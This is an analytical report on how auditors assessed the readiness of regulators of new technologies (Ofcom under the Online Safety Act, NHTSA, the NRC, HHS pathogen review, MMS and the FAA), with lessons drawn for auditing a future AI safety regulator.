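Most of the audit's numbers were roughly right, but its dates were too early. The later figures below come from the December 2023 hearing; Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026); and a timetable in SCL's *Ofcom updates on implementation timetable for Online Safety Act 2023* (2025).

| | In the July 2023 audit | Later figure | Source of later figure |
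|---|---|---|---|
| Documents to write | More than 40 | More than 50 by December 2023 | Public Accounts Committee |
| Services under close supervision | About 20 | About 40 by December 2023 | Public Accounts Committee |
| Budget for 2024-25 | £66 million (provisional) | £63 million | Public Accounts Committee |
| First fees from industry | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | Public Accounts Committee |
| Online safety staff | More than 450 | 450 added by October 2026 | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee |
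| All duties in operation | 2025 at the earliest | Final policy on the last duties due by mid-2027 | SCL |

The staffing forecast was almost exact, but it did not show whether Ofcom had enough of the right people. In June 2026 the science secretary, Liz Kendall, announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which Ofcom would have to enforce. *June progress statement* (Kendall, 2026) says she had already asked Cheshire for an urgent review of whether Ofcom had the right capabilities. Cheshire told MPs in October that Ofcom was about the right size but would need more resources, particularly for the ban.

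Ofcom met its 18-month deadline for the main codes at the end of April 2025, as Dawes told a UK Parliament committee that year, but the extra duties for the biggest services fell far behind. The NAO had warned that the timetable might slip if ministers kept changing the Bill, but a major cause of the delay was a court challenge to the regulations that decide which services count as the biggest. The challenge ended only in August 2025. Ofcom postponed its register of these services from the end of 2024 to about July 2026, and the government wrote to express its "deep disappointment".

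The government also delayed a duty on companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency. The UK Government's *Communications Act 2003 fourteenth report* records that the government cancelled the planned start date in November 2025. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) gives the new date as 7 April 2026.

The warning about overseas companies came true. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Ofcom had started with small, risky services, most of them abroad. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and they usually have assets in Britain that Ofcom could pursue.

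Enforcement can work even when fines go unpaid. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000, mostly for having no age checks, and reported that the provider had since introduced them (Ofcom, 2026). An auditor who looked only at money collected would miss that change.

The weakness in evaluation also lasted. In 2025 the government cited to a Lords committee a steering group through which the department and Ofcom were supposed to coordinate their monitoring and evaluation. *FOIA request about the DSIT/Ofcom Online Safety Monitoring & Evaluation Steering Group* (privacyx, 2026) reports that when a researcher asked about the group, the department replied that it had been "short-lived" and that the department held no minutes. The department may have done useful work elsewhere, and the Act gives it until October 2028 to complete its formal review. But in October 2026, more than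 three years after the NAO's recommendation, Cheshire was still telling MPs that Ofcom needed to share some metrics with them.

### Whether the rules are working

Ofcom has enough data for a rough comparison over time. In October 2026 it published its *Report on content harmful to children*, the first in a series that the Act requires at least every three years. William (2026) reported in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* that, about nine months after the child safety duties came into force in July 2025, the new measures had not "significantly" changed how many children suffered harm from social media.

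There has been more progress on what companies do. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) found that services were introducing age checks at an "unprecedented scale". The report draws on information from 32 services, according to Miah and Littlewood (2026), in *Online Safety*, so it cannot describe all 100,000 services. Internet Matters research, summarised in ESCB's *Online Safety Act Report 2026* (2026), found that families saw more age checks but widely thought them easy to get around.

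Several people who helped to shape the Act discussed the disappointing result in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Jeremy Wright, a former minister, said that a lack of improvement might not be failure if online harms were multiplying. He also thought the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than it was prepared to do. Lorna Woods, a law professor, said that Ofcom had concentrated on the measures the Act specifically mentions, and that it was hard to judge a system when enforcement had barely begun. Damian Collins, another former minister, argued that Ofcom had misread the Act, which he believes requires companies to look for illegal content proactively. By his account, Ofcom says it does not.

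These witnesses have an obvious reason to blame the regulator rather than the law, and Wright admitted his "parental responsibility" for the Act. The disagreement still matters for an auditor, because if Wright is right about multiplying harms, children might have been worse off without the Act, and a flat trend would hide a real benefit. Even a perfect baseline would not settle this, because data from before the rules can't show what would have happened without them.

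### What the audit missed

The NAO said enforcement against overseas companies would be hard, but it did not point out that Ofcom cannot obtain a business disruption order just because a company has not paid a fine. If a site blocks British users or adds age checks after Ofcom fines it, the breach is over and Ofcom can no longer make the threat Dawes had described to MPs. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might change this. An auditor could probably have found the gap in 2023 by imagining a pornography site with no British assets and following its case through the Bill, clause by clause, from the first warning letter to the payment of a fine.

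The audit also gave little attention to lawsuits. In 2023 some large companies told the National Audit Office that Ofcom's resources far exceeded those of their own compliance teams. By October 2026 Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, one of two lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. The size of a company's compliance team was a poor guide to what it could spend on a court case.

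The NAO also didn't report how Ofcom interpreted its most important duties. If it had asked Ofcom whether companies would have to search for illegal content, and published the answer in July 2023, Parliament could have settled the point before passing the Bill. The NAO could have done this without questioning the merits of the policy, because it would only have been reporting how Ofcom understood it.

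The NAO did not discuss generative AI either. Munby told the PAC that the Act covers AI-generated content in the same way as content made by people. According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), MPs later asked for legislation covering generative AI platforms themselves, and the government refused. The auditors are harder to blame for this omission, because ChatGPT was only weeks old when they started collecting evidence, and ministers and Parliament choose which technologies to regulate.

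### What a preparedness audit can establish

The NAO established how many staff Ofcom had, what it had spent, which plans existed and which data were missing. This information is useful because a regulator with no staff, budget or plan will almost certainly fail, and an early audit gives the government time to act. The finding about the baseline was especially valuable because nobody can measure a baseline once the rules have begun.

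The audit could not establish whether the regulation would reduce harm. The National Audit Office acknowledged this, noting that good preparation was only part of what would make the new system effective. The auditors also could not observe how Ofcom's staff would behave when a company refused to cooperate. A legislature should therefore read "a good start" as a judgement on the preparations up to that date, not as a forecast of success.

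### Preparing to audit an AI safety regulator

Much of the method would work for an AI safety regulator whose statute is still changing. If Congress were considering a bill to make CAISSI a regulator with its own powers, going further than the bill a House committee approved in 2026, the GAO could start its audit before the final vote, while its findings could still affect the text.

An auditor would first need to sort the regulator's preparations by how useful they would remain if the legislation were amended. Ofcom's early research stayed useful because it dealt with harms that were likely to remain in the Bill. For an AI safety regulator, being able to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack would be useful under almost any statute, but a computer system for handling licence applications would be wasted if Congress dropped licensing. The auditor could ask how much the regulator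 had spent on each kind of work, and whether managers had a plan for a late change.

The regulator should also measure a baseline before the rules begin. It could have testers try the same set of attacks on the safeguards of every leading model and record how many succeed. If it first does this a year after the rules begin, it won't know whether the safeguards improved during that year.

The auditor should also rehearse enforcement on paper with at least two imaginary companies. One is a large American developer that challenges the regulator's first order in court. The other is a small foreign developer that has put a dangerous model online for anyone to download and has no assets in the country. A regulator prepared for the court challenge might still have no effective way to act against the foreign developer, because a fine would go unpaid and blocking the developer's website would not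 remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Some of the Ofcom audit would be a poor model for auditing a regulator of advanced AI. Ofcom had to consider more than 100,000 services, so headcount and automated monitoring were central. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so their regulator could be much smaller, but its staff would need to understand the models in depth. Presentations by officials would be weak evidence of that understanding.

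The pace of AI is a bigger difficulty. Ofcom began preparing in 2020, and the child safety duties came into force in July 2025. An AI safety regulator that took five years to prepare would start regulating models very different from the ones it had prepared for. Even the Ofcom audit's count of documents was out of date within five months. A single preparedness audit would not be enough. The auditor should plan to return when the statute passes, when the first powers begin and a year after that.

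## How have regulators of other new technologies fared under audit?

Other regulators have had to oversee technologies that changed faster than their staff could learn them. American auditors have examined the oversight of automated vehicles, new kinds of nuclear reactor, research on altered viruses, drones and commercial rockets. They often found that the agency did not know whether it had the skills it needed, and agencies have been slow to find out.

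### Automated vehicles

The US Department of Transportation has nine agencies, most of which cover one form of transport. Its road safety agency is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). GAO's *Automated Technologies* (2020), requested by a House subcommittee, examined whether the department's staff could oversee automation such as self-driving cars and automatic train braking.

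The auditors first drew up a list of the skills required by interviewing 15 organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University, the technology company Aptiv and the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. Regulatory expertise, engineering, data analysis and cybersecurity came up most often. The list is sensible. Regulatory expertise was needed because nearly half of the 73 federal vehicle safety standards referred to a human driver, and someone would have to work out how they applied to a car without one. Cybersecurity mattered because in 2015 two researchers had taken remote control of a Jeep and stopped it on a busy highway. But the interviews overstate how much the organisations agreed, because the auditors added to the list as they went and asked later interviewees to pick from it.

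The auditors then looked at what the department knew about its staff's skills. In 2016 and 2020, its human resources office had asked staff to rate their own skills and compared the answers with their supervisors' ratings. The surveys left out statisticians and mathematicians, who may analyse the data that automated vehicles produce, and covered only the cybersecurity staff who protected the department's own networks. Officials said surveying everyone who oversees automation would take too many resources. The GAO pointed out that the 2020 survey had included administrative assistants and financial analysts.

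Even when a survey revealed a gap, the department did little about it. The 2016 survey found that engineers were weak in data analysis, but none of the three agencies the auditors examined had offered training in it. The human resources office and the agencies each thought the other was responsible for training. The department also had a target of reducing the "criticality" of its skill gaps by 5%, but its staff could not explain how they had calculated it.

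The department met its staffing goal for engineers but not for data analysts. Between early 2018 and mid-2020, the number of engineers rose from 4,718 to 4,956, above the goal of 4,867, while the number of data analysts fell from 3,419 to 3,340, short of the goal of 3,522. The engineering figure covers 17 kinds of engineer, including civil engineers, so the department could have met that goal without hiring anyone who understood the software in a self-driving car.

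The department agreed with three of the four recommendations: to identify its cybersecurity jobs, to assess skills in the jobs that oversee automation, and to find out which recruiting methods worked. It objected to measuring progress on skill gaps every year, because it thought a full assessment every three years was enough. The auditors reworded that recommendation to make clear that they wanted regular checks on training and recruitment, not a full survey every year.

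All four recommendations were still open in January 2026. The department told the GAO that it had not yet assessed skills in the key jobs. It planned to do so once it had a dedicated workforce planner, but it did not say when it would have one.

The audit therefore found that the department did not know whether its staff were competent, not that they were incompetent. More than five years later, the department still did not know. The auditors had not evaluated the quality of the surveys either. Self-ratings are weak evidence in a new field, because an engineer who has never worked with machine learning may not realise how much there is to know. A three-year survey cycle would be an even bigger problem for a body that tests AI models, because many of the skills on its list might not have existed when it last surveyed its staff.

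### Later audits of NHTSA

Later audits of NHTSA itself focused more on its speed than its skills. DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit begun without a request from Congress, examined how NHTSA investigates possible defects in cars. According to Global News, 26 of 27 sampled investigations from 2018 and 2019 missed the agency's own time targets.

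A failure rate that high could mean that there were too few investigators or that they worked too slowly. It could also mean that the targets were unrealistic and managers had stopped taking them seriously. An auditor needs to find out which, because hiring more investigators will not fix unrealistic targets.

The DOT Office of Inspector General made 12 recommendations. NHTSA rejected one and proposed a different action, and the office then listed all 12 as "resolved but open". "Resolved" here means that the two sides had settled what NHTSA would do, but a legislator who saw only that word could easily think NHTSA had already done it.

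NHTSA was also slow to write rules. The GAO investigated the delays and recommended that the agency adopt standard methods of managing project schedules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA’s Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. By December 2024, NHTSA had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress required in laws passed in 2012, 2015 and 2021. In a separate audit of driver assistance technologies, the GAO made five recommendations, including one to finish a plan for updating the government's safety ratings for new cars.

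### Advanced nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants. When the GAO audited it, all the reactors in operation used ordinary water as a coolant, and the NRC had mostly used its rules to license reactors of that kind. Many of the newer designs use liquid metal, gas or molten salt instead. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) examined how the NRC had changed its licensing process and whether the changes had prepared it for these designs. The auditors read the NRC's guidance and budget documents and interviewed 17 outside individuals and groups, including reactor developers, academics and former NRC staff.

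The NRC had made some useful changes. It now gave each application a core team of specialists for the whole review, and it encouraged developers to discuss their designs before applying. Some interviewees said both changes helped, but one doubted there would be enough teams once several applications arrived together.

Staffing was the main worry. From fiscal year 2016 to 2021, the number of staff who licensed new reactors fell by an average of 16% a year, a rate that would leave an office with about 42% of its staff after five years. The NRC found in its own analysis that its advanced reactor division was 57 people short in fiscal year 2023, just as it expected many more applications.

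The NRC also competed for staff with the companies it regulated. Some interviewees told the GAO that developers could offer more than the NRC could, and nearly all the developers interviewed had hired former NRC staff to help them through licensing. The NRC could pay a recruit a bonus of up to half a year's basic pay, but it did not know whether its bonuses worked. Officials said they could not measure the effect because they had no data on what would have happened without the bonuses.

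Measuring the effect of hiring bonuses is difficult, but the NRC could compare how many candidates accepted job offers with and without a bonus, or how long recruits in each group stayed. The comparison would be imperfect, since managers offer bonuses for the jobs that are hardest to fill, but it would be better than nothing.

The auditors also found that the NRC had no procedure for an unusual but important situation that arose in June 2020, when it accepted an incomplete application from the company Oklo for a very small reactor. It did so partly because the design was the first of its kind. The missing information kept staff from setting a reliable timetable. In January 2022 the NRC denied the application, though Oklo could apply again. Oklo said the denial had discouraged private investment in advanced reactors.

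The NRC told the GAO in a letter that it was in "general agreement" with the draft report (NRC, 2023). The NRC's record since then is mixed, according to the GAO.

| What the GAO recommended | What had happened by the latest update |
|---|---|
| Finish the guidance on discussions before an application | Implemented in March 2024 |
| Explain how developers should deal with the NRC's expert safety committee | Implemented in April 2025 |
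| Measure whether recruitment and retention incentives work | Open; the NRC expected to finish by September 2026 |
| Write a procedure for scheduling reviews of incomplete applications | Open; the NRC said in April 2026 that it would not do this |

The NRC's refusal is defensible. It says it will very rarely accept incomplete applications in future, and will instead start reviewing parts of an application before formally accepting it. If it sticks to that, it will seldom need the procedure. The GAO still wants the procedure because a new design may change during the review. A recommendation can therefore stay open either because competent people disagree about it or because the regulator has neglected it.

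### Research on altered pathogens

Some scientists alter viruses to learn how they might come to spread among people. The work may help with preparing for a pandemic, but an altered virus that escaped could also start one. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created an extra review for the riskiest proposals. It works like this:

1. A researcher applies for money to an HHS agency, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH).
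2. The agency decides whether the work is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning a likely cause of a pandemic that someone has made more infectious or more harmful.
3. If so, it refers the proposal to a group of experts from across the department, who weigh the risks and benefits.
4. The group makes a recommendation, which the agency does not have to follow.

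In a 2020 relief law, Congress ordered audits of the COVID-19 response, including GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The auditors used the five elements of effective oversight, as they had with the Select Agent Program. They read HHS policies and the records of two funded projects, and interviewed 10 experts.

The group had reviewed only three proposals by September 2022, all from the same NIH institute. The group approved two of them, both on bird flu. The institute funded the third after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

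That figure may mean that almost nobody proposes such work, or that agencies were failing to refer proposals they should have. The auditors traced the uncertainty to the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which HHS had never defined. One expert said that it could mean "more likely than not" to some people and "certain" to others. NIH officials told the GAO that the criteria were clear enough, but the institute that had made all three referrals had written its own guidance instructing staff to include doubtful cases.

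An auditor could test this more directly by asking independent experts to read a random sample of proposals that the agencies had not referred. Without knowing what the agencies had decided, the experts would say which ones they would have referred. If they picked out several, the review would be missing dangerous work. The same test would suit an AI safety body that relies on companies to say which of their models are dangerous enough to need testing.

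The auditors could not assess the group's technical expertise, because HHS did not disclose enough about its members. HHS said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research. The GAO accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but thought HHS could publish the members' qualifications without endangering anyone. The group's lack of binding power mattered less, at least in the two funded projects, because the institute attached conditions matching the group's recommendations.

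Some research fell outside the review. HHS did not oversee privately funded work on an enhanced pathogen unless the pathogen was on the select agent list, and White House officials could not say how much of this work there was. CDC, which keeps the list for human diseases, sometimes had to depend on people volunteering information. In April 2021, for example, someone at a research institution told it about a planned experiment that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. That November, CDC added certain combinations of that virus and the original SARS virus to the list.

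CDC had a good reason for not listing the ordinary COVID-19 virus. Listing it would have required laboratories to register and report every patient sample that contained it, which would have slowed testing and the development of treatments. CDC could exempt laboratories during an emergency, but only for 60 days. The auditors recommended that CDC assess the risk from this limit and ask Congress for more flexibility if necessary.

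HHS agreed to that recommendation, and CDC asked for the new power in June 2023. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the other two, which were to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the review. GAO listed both as still open in its last update on the audit, in March 2025, and its *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that HHS had not implemented them by December 2025.

In that later audit, the GAO examined how HHS agencies assess the risks of pathogen research in general. It found that the agencies' procedures were broadly consistent with federal biosafety guidance, but that HHS did not tell the public how many higher-risk projects it supported or what precautions it had required. The GAO recommended that HHS disclose this information, and HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed.

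By then the White House had called for a pause in federal funding of dangerous research of this kind, in an executive order of May 2025. NIH suspended its funding the next month until a new policy was in place. Even with a pause, officials need a definition of this research to decide which projects to stop.

### Drones and commercial rockets

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees commercial space launches. In 2019 the GAO recommended that the FAA's space office forecast its workload and improve its surveys of staff skills before the industry grew. By December 2020 the office had made some progress on the forecasts but had not fully implemented the recommendations.

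The FAA's human resources office considered several ways in which drone technology might develop and worked out which skills the agency would need in each. It identified engineering, data analysis and cybersecurity as necessary, the same technical skills that the 15 organisations had named. An AI safety body could use this method too, because it does not depend on a single forecast.

The FAA was weaker on overall planning. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter from the GAO's acting head to the transportation secretary, again urged the FAA to produce a comprehensive drone strategy. It also called for a comprehensive plan for automated vehicles, which the GAO had first recommended in November 2017.

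### Weaknesses that recur

The audits of automated vehicles, reactors and pathogens were thorough enough to compare.

| | Automated vehicles | Advanced reactors | Altered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency did not know | Whether its data and cybersecurity staff had the right skills | Whether its hiring incentives worked | Whether it saw every proposal it should |
| What it had left unclear | Who had to provide training | How to schedule an incomplete application | What "reasonably anticipated" meant |
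| Recommendations implemented | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

All three agencies lacked a measurement they needed to manage their work, though some gaps were worse than others. The NRC counted its staff every year and knew how many more it needed, while the transportation department had not even surveyed the people who mattered most. Ofcom similarly lacked a baseline, so the weakness is not limited to American agencies.

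Unclear scope did the most damage in the pathogen review, because a proposal that nobody refers gets no special review. When the transportation department was confused over training, auditors could see that the courses did not exist, but a missed referral leaves no such evidence. Any AI safety body that acts only when a model meets some definition should expect an auditor to ask who applies the definition and who checks the models left out.

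The three audits checked whether the agencies had surveyed, recruited, trained and organised people properly, but none tested whether staff could do the technical work. An agency that manages its staff well in these ways is more likely to be competent, but its reviewers might still overlook a serious flaw in an unfamiliar design.

### Whether auditors pressed for speed or for safety

In its reactor audit, the GAO mostly pressed for faster reviews. It justified each of its four recommendations by citing delay, cost or uncertainty for developers. None dealt with whether NRC staff would notice a dangerous flaw in a molten-salt reactor. The GAO did want more skilled staff, which would also help with safety, but it warned mainly that a shortage would slow reviews.

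This is partly because two Republican lawmakers, Shelley Moore Capito and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, requested the audit and asked whether the NRC was ready to review applications. After its release, McMorris Rodgers said the audit supported the case for a "modern, efficient, predictable" system of regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Republicans confirm NRC must better prepare to review advanced nuclear reactor applications*.

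Members of the NRC's expert safety committee saw a risk in this. Its officials told the auditors that they could not say precisely in advance when the committee would review a design or how much the review would cover. They thought the committee was most valuable when it could look broadly at safety, especially with new technology. The GAO asked only for clearer information, and the NRC's new guidance includes estimated review times. The estimates will help developers plan, but they could pressure the committee to finish a difficult review before it is ready.

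The pathogen audit focused more on safety than on speed, since its main aim was to make sure that no dangerous proposal escaped review. But one of its three recommendations was partly about speed, because CDC needed a way to oversee risky research without delaying the response to a pandemic. The government carried out only that recommendation.

When NHTSA investigates a possible defect, working faster can improve safety, because each extra month can leave people driving a dangerous car. "Too slow" is therefore a different criticism for a regulator that approves products before sale than for one that investigates them afterwards.

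An AI safety body may do both kinds of work. If a legislature asks an auditor only how long the body's tests delay the release of new models, the body can improve its audit results by testing less. The legislature should also ask how often the tests miss a serious weakness that someone finds after release.

### Which faults the agencies repaired

The three audits produced 11 recommendations, and the agencies had implemented three by the latest updates. Those three resulted in documents, namely two pieces of NRC guidance and a CDC assessment with a request for new powers. Five of the 11 recommendations concerned staff skills or recruitment, and all five were still open.

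Documents are a tempting way to close an audit recommendation because they are easier to produce than skills and an auditor can easily confirm that they exist. NHTSA, for instance, satisfied an earlier GAO recommendation on the privacy of data from connected cars by publishing a web page that explained its role and emailing the industry about it. NHTSA did exactly what the GAO had asked, but the page does not show whether anyone's data became safer.

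Ease is only part of the explanation, though, because some short documents remain unwritten. HHS has not defined "reasonably anticipated", although it could do so in a page or two. It may have been waiting for the wider policy review already under way in 2023, which it cited in its reply to the auditors.

Three out of 11 is low, but these audits vary in age. According to the GAO, agencies across the US government had implemented 77% of its recommendations five years after it made them, and the transportation department had implemented 70%. Only the automated vehicles audit is old enough to compare fairly with those rates. The department has implemented none of that audit's four recommendations, which is poor even against its own 70% rate. The NRC and HHS still have time to implement more of theirs.

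The wider record on biosafety is much better. Over about a decade, the GAO made 58 recommendations to strengthen the safety and security of pathogen research, and federal departments had implemented 49 of them (84%) by December 2025. Agencies in a technical field can act on audits, even if they leave some of the hardest recommendations until last.

### Why these cases do not show how common the weaknesses are

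Auditors and legislators tend to choose to examine subjects that already worry them. The GAO examined pathogen research after a series of laboratory accidents and controversial experiments. The inspector general chose NHTSA's defect investigations because they affect public safety.

Auditing regulators because legislators have heard complaints about them can make skill gaps look much more common than they are. Suppose a country has 100 regulators, of which 20 have serious skill gaps. Legislators hear complaints about 15 of those 20 and about 5 of the other 80, and they request audits of all the regulators that drew complaints. The auditors would find serious gaps in 15 of the 20 bodies they examined, or 75%, although the rate among all 100 regulators is 20%.

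The interviews are similarly limited because the GAO did not choose its 15 organisations, 17 reactor interviewees or 10 pathogen experts at random. It warned that their views might not represent anyone else's. To learn how common skill gaps are among regulators of new technology, an auditor would have to ask all of those regulators, or a random sample of them, the same questions.

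## Do audits prevent regulatory failure?

Auditors had criticised the American regulators of offshore drilling and aircraft design before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, but their warnings did not prevent these disasters. This can happen because a regulator fails to act on a correct warning, or because the auditors don't examine the weakness that leads to the disaster. Better follow-up could fix only the first problem.

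### What auditors had reported about offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, enforced safety rules for offshore drilling. It also collected royalties, the government's share of the proceeds from oil and gas. The department took in more than $9 billion from oil and gas in fiscal year 2009, so collection errors could be very expensive.

Most of the auditors' work concerned that money. In June 2010, two months after the explosion, Rusco gave Congress a list of 26 related reports and testimonies that the GAO had issued since 2004. Sixteen of the titles mention royalties or revenue, and none is about the safety of offshore drilling.

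Some of the GAO's findings were relevant to safety. In March 2010 it reported that 27% to 44% of inspectors had left their posts at four offshore district offices between 2004 and 2008, partly because oil companies paid much better. But the GAO was examining whether the department measured oil and gas correctly, and it recommended better training and retention for the staff who did the measuring. The GAO also found that MMS had missed required offshore production inspections, but these check the volume of oil and gas, not the risk of a well exploding. According to Rusco, MMS completed only about half of them in 2007 because of cleanup work after hurricanes.

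The department's inspector general also concentrated on royalties, and on staff misconduct. Earl Devaney, then the inspector general, summarised seven reports on MMS for a House committee in *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney* (Devaney, 2008). The four he considered most substantive covered lease terms, checks on royalty payments, allegations of false claims, and a programme under which companies paid royalties in oil instead of cash. The other three dealt with misconduct. Nearly a third of the staff in one division had taken gifts from oil and gas companies, and the inspector general described a "culture of ethical failure", according to Federal News Network. Devaney set up a special unit to monitor MMS, but its job was to oversee royalties. He told the committee that MMS had already become a "decidedly different" place.

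One investigation came closer to addressing safety. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) examined allegations that MMS employees in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts from oil and gas producers before 2007. The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, was most concerned about how easily offshore inspectors moved between industry and government. She sent the report to the interior secretary in May 2010, a month after the explosion.

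### The faults behind the explosion

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon were preparing to seal BP's Macondo well and leave it for a time. They had carried out a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to check whether oil or gas leaks in past the seal. They went ahead although the well was not secure. The explosion that followed killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history.

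No regulator had to look at the test results before the crew continued. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) says such a review might have revealed the leak. The report also criticises the industry and the government for trusting blowout preventers, stacks of valves on the seabed that are supposed to close a well in an emergency. Several earlier reports had documented the preventers' weaknesses. MMS had about one inspector for every 54 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with one for every five in the Pacific region, and it had not analysed offshore incidents for any year after 2000.

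More inspections might not have helped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had missed nearly a third of its required inspections of the Deepwater Horizon rig in the 28 months before the 2010 explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil rig missed inspections, records show* (2010). But the inspectors who visited found no sign of trouble, and three weeks before the explosion they recorded that the blowout preventer was working properly. An auditor who only counted missed inspections would have recommended more visits of the same kind.

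The GAO and the inspector general had therefore found weaknesses in MMS, but not the most important ones. If MMS had carried out all their recommendations by early 2010, it would have measured oil more accurately, trained its measurement staff better and enforced a stricter code on gifts. The crew could still have misread the pressure test without anyone from the government checking it. Keeping more of its experienced inspectors might have made MMS a better safety regulator in the long run, but the GAO published its findings on turnover only 36 days before the explosion.

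MMS also had little support for becoming stricter. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, appointed by President Obama, concluded that MMS had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling because it also collected the revenue, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The trade publication Oil & Gas IQ reports the commission's view that the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had not actively supported better regulation. An accurate audit would have had to overcome that opposition too. The commission stressed that the immediate causes of the spill were mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean.

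### What an audit of drilling safety could have found

In May 2010 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, asked the inspector general to investigate how MMS regulated safety. A joint team from the inspector general's office and the department did most of the work in nine weeks. They interviewed more than 140 employees, surveyed nearly 400 and read over 2,000 documents. Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) sets out what they found about permits:

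- In the New Orleans district, requests to modify wells had risen by 71% between 2005 and 2009, and the office had a backlog of about 400.
- About 20% of the 3,370 drilling permits that the Gulf region had approved since 2005 allowed at least one departure from the normal rules. Interviews suggested that engineers might be approving departures without proper justification, and the investigators were particularly concerned about those for deepwater drilling.
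- Engineers on call at night had to rule on operators' requests without access to the permit databases. One described writing down the details and making an educated guess.

The investigators found no evidence that overwork had led to improper approvals, and employees may have spoken more freely after a disaster than they would have before it. But the permit figures went back to 2005, so an auditor could have collected most of them in 2009 if asked about drilling safety, or if it had chosen to look.

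A legislature should therefore name the disaster it fears when it asks for an audit. If a committee worries about AI-assisted biological attacks, it should request an audit of the tests for that danger. A general audit of an AI safety body could easily end up focusing on contracts and travel expenses.

### How the government reformed drilling regulation

The Interior Department broke up MMS. It moved revenue collection to a separate office, according to its *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, and in October 2011 it made a new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement responsible for safety. From November 2011, drilling companies had to run a safety management system covering all their operations. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council welcomed this requirement because detailed rules had lagged behind the technology. Inspectors could also no longer inspect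 their former employers, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

The audits probably influenced some of these changes. The rule on former employers, for example, addressed Kendall's main concern. But the audits' effect is hard to separate from that of the explosion, which had created enormous pressure for reform. *A New Horizon*, which the inspector general published in December 2010, acknowledged that the regulator had known about most of the problems for some time and was already dealing with them.

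The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called for an independent safety agency, but the reforms kept the new bureau within the Interior Department. The commission also warned against "fighting the last war", meaning fixing the faults that caused one disaster but missing the cause of the next.

### Delegated certification of aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers do some of the checking on its behalf. This is delegated certification. The main version of it is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and it works roughly like this:

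1. A manufacturer such as Boeing applies to the FAA to certify a design.
2. The FAA decides which checks to do itself and which to leave to the manufacturer.
3. A special unit of the manufacturer's employees does the delegated checks and approves those parts of the design for the FAA.
4. FAA staff supervise the unit, and the FAA issues the certificate.

The arrangement draws on Boeing's engineers, who know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and taxpayers do not have to pay for a second team of the same size. The risk is that the people who approve the design are employed by the company that wants to sell the aircraft.

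The Transportation Department's inspector general warned about ODA twice before the crashes. In a June 2011 audit, the office reported that the FAA had given up much of its role in choosing the people who approved designs for it. The FAA had appointed them individually under an older system, but ODA let companies select their own. An October 2015 audit, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process for Organization Designation Authorization*, found that the FAA could not reliably work out how many staff it needed to supervise these companies and did not direct its supervision at the riskiest work.

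### How the FAA missed the flaw in the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that Boeing had sold since the 1960s. Its new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

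The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's February 2021 audit of the Boeing 737 Max's certification, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concludes that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process. But the auditors found that the FAA's guidance did not properly cover new technology in an existing aircraft model, and that FAA staff did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also found that ODA's structure did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent" of Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

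The earlier audits of the FAA came much closer to identifying the fault than the audits of MMS had. They did not mention MCAS, the new software that could push the aircraft's nose down on its own, but they had warned that the FAA was weak at supervising the people who approved designs and at finding the riskiest work. If the FAA had fixed the second weakness promptly, its engineers might have chosen to examine MCAS themselves.

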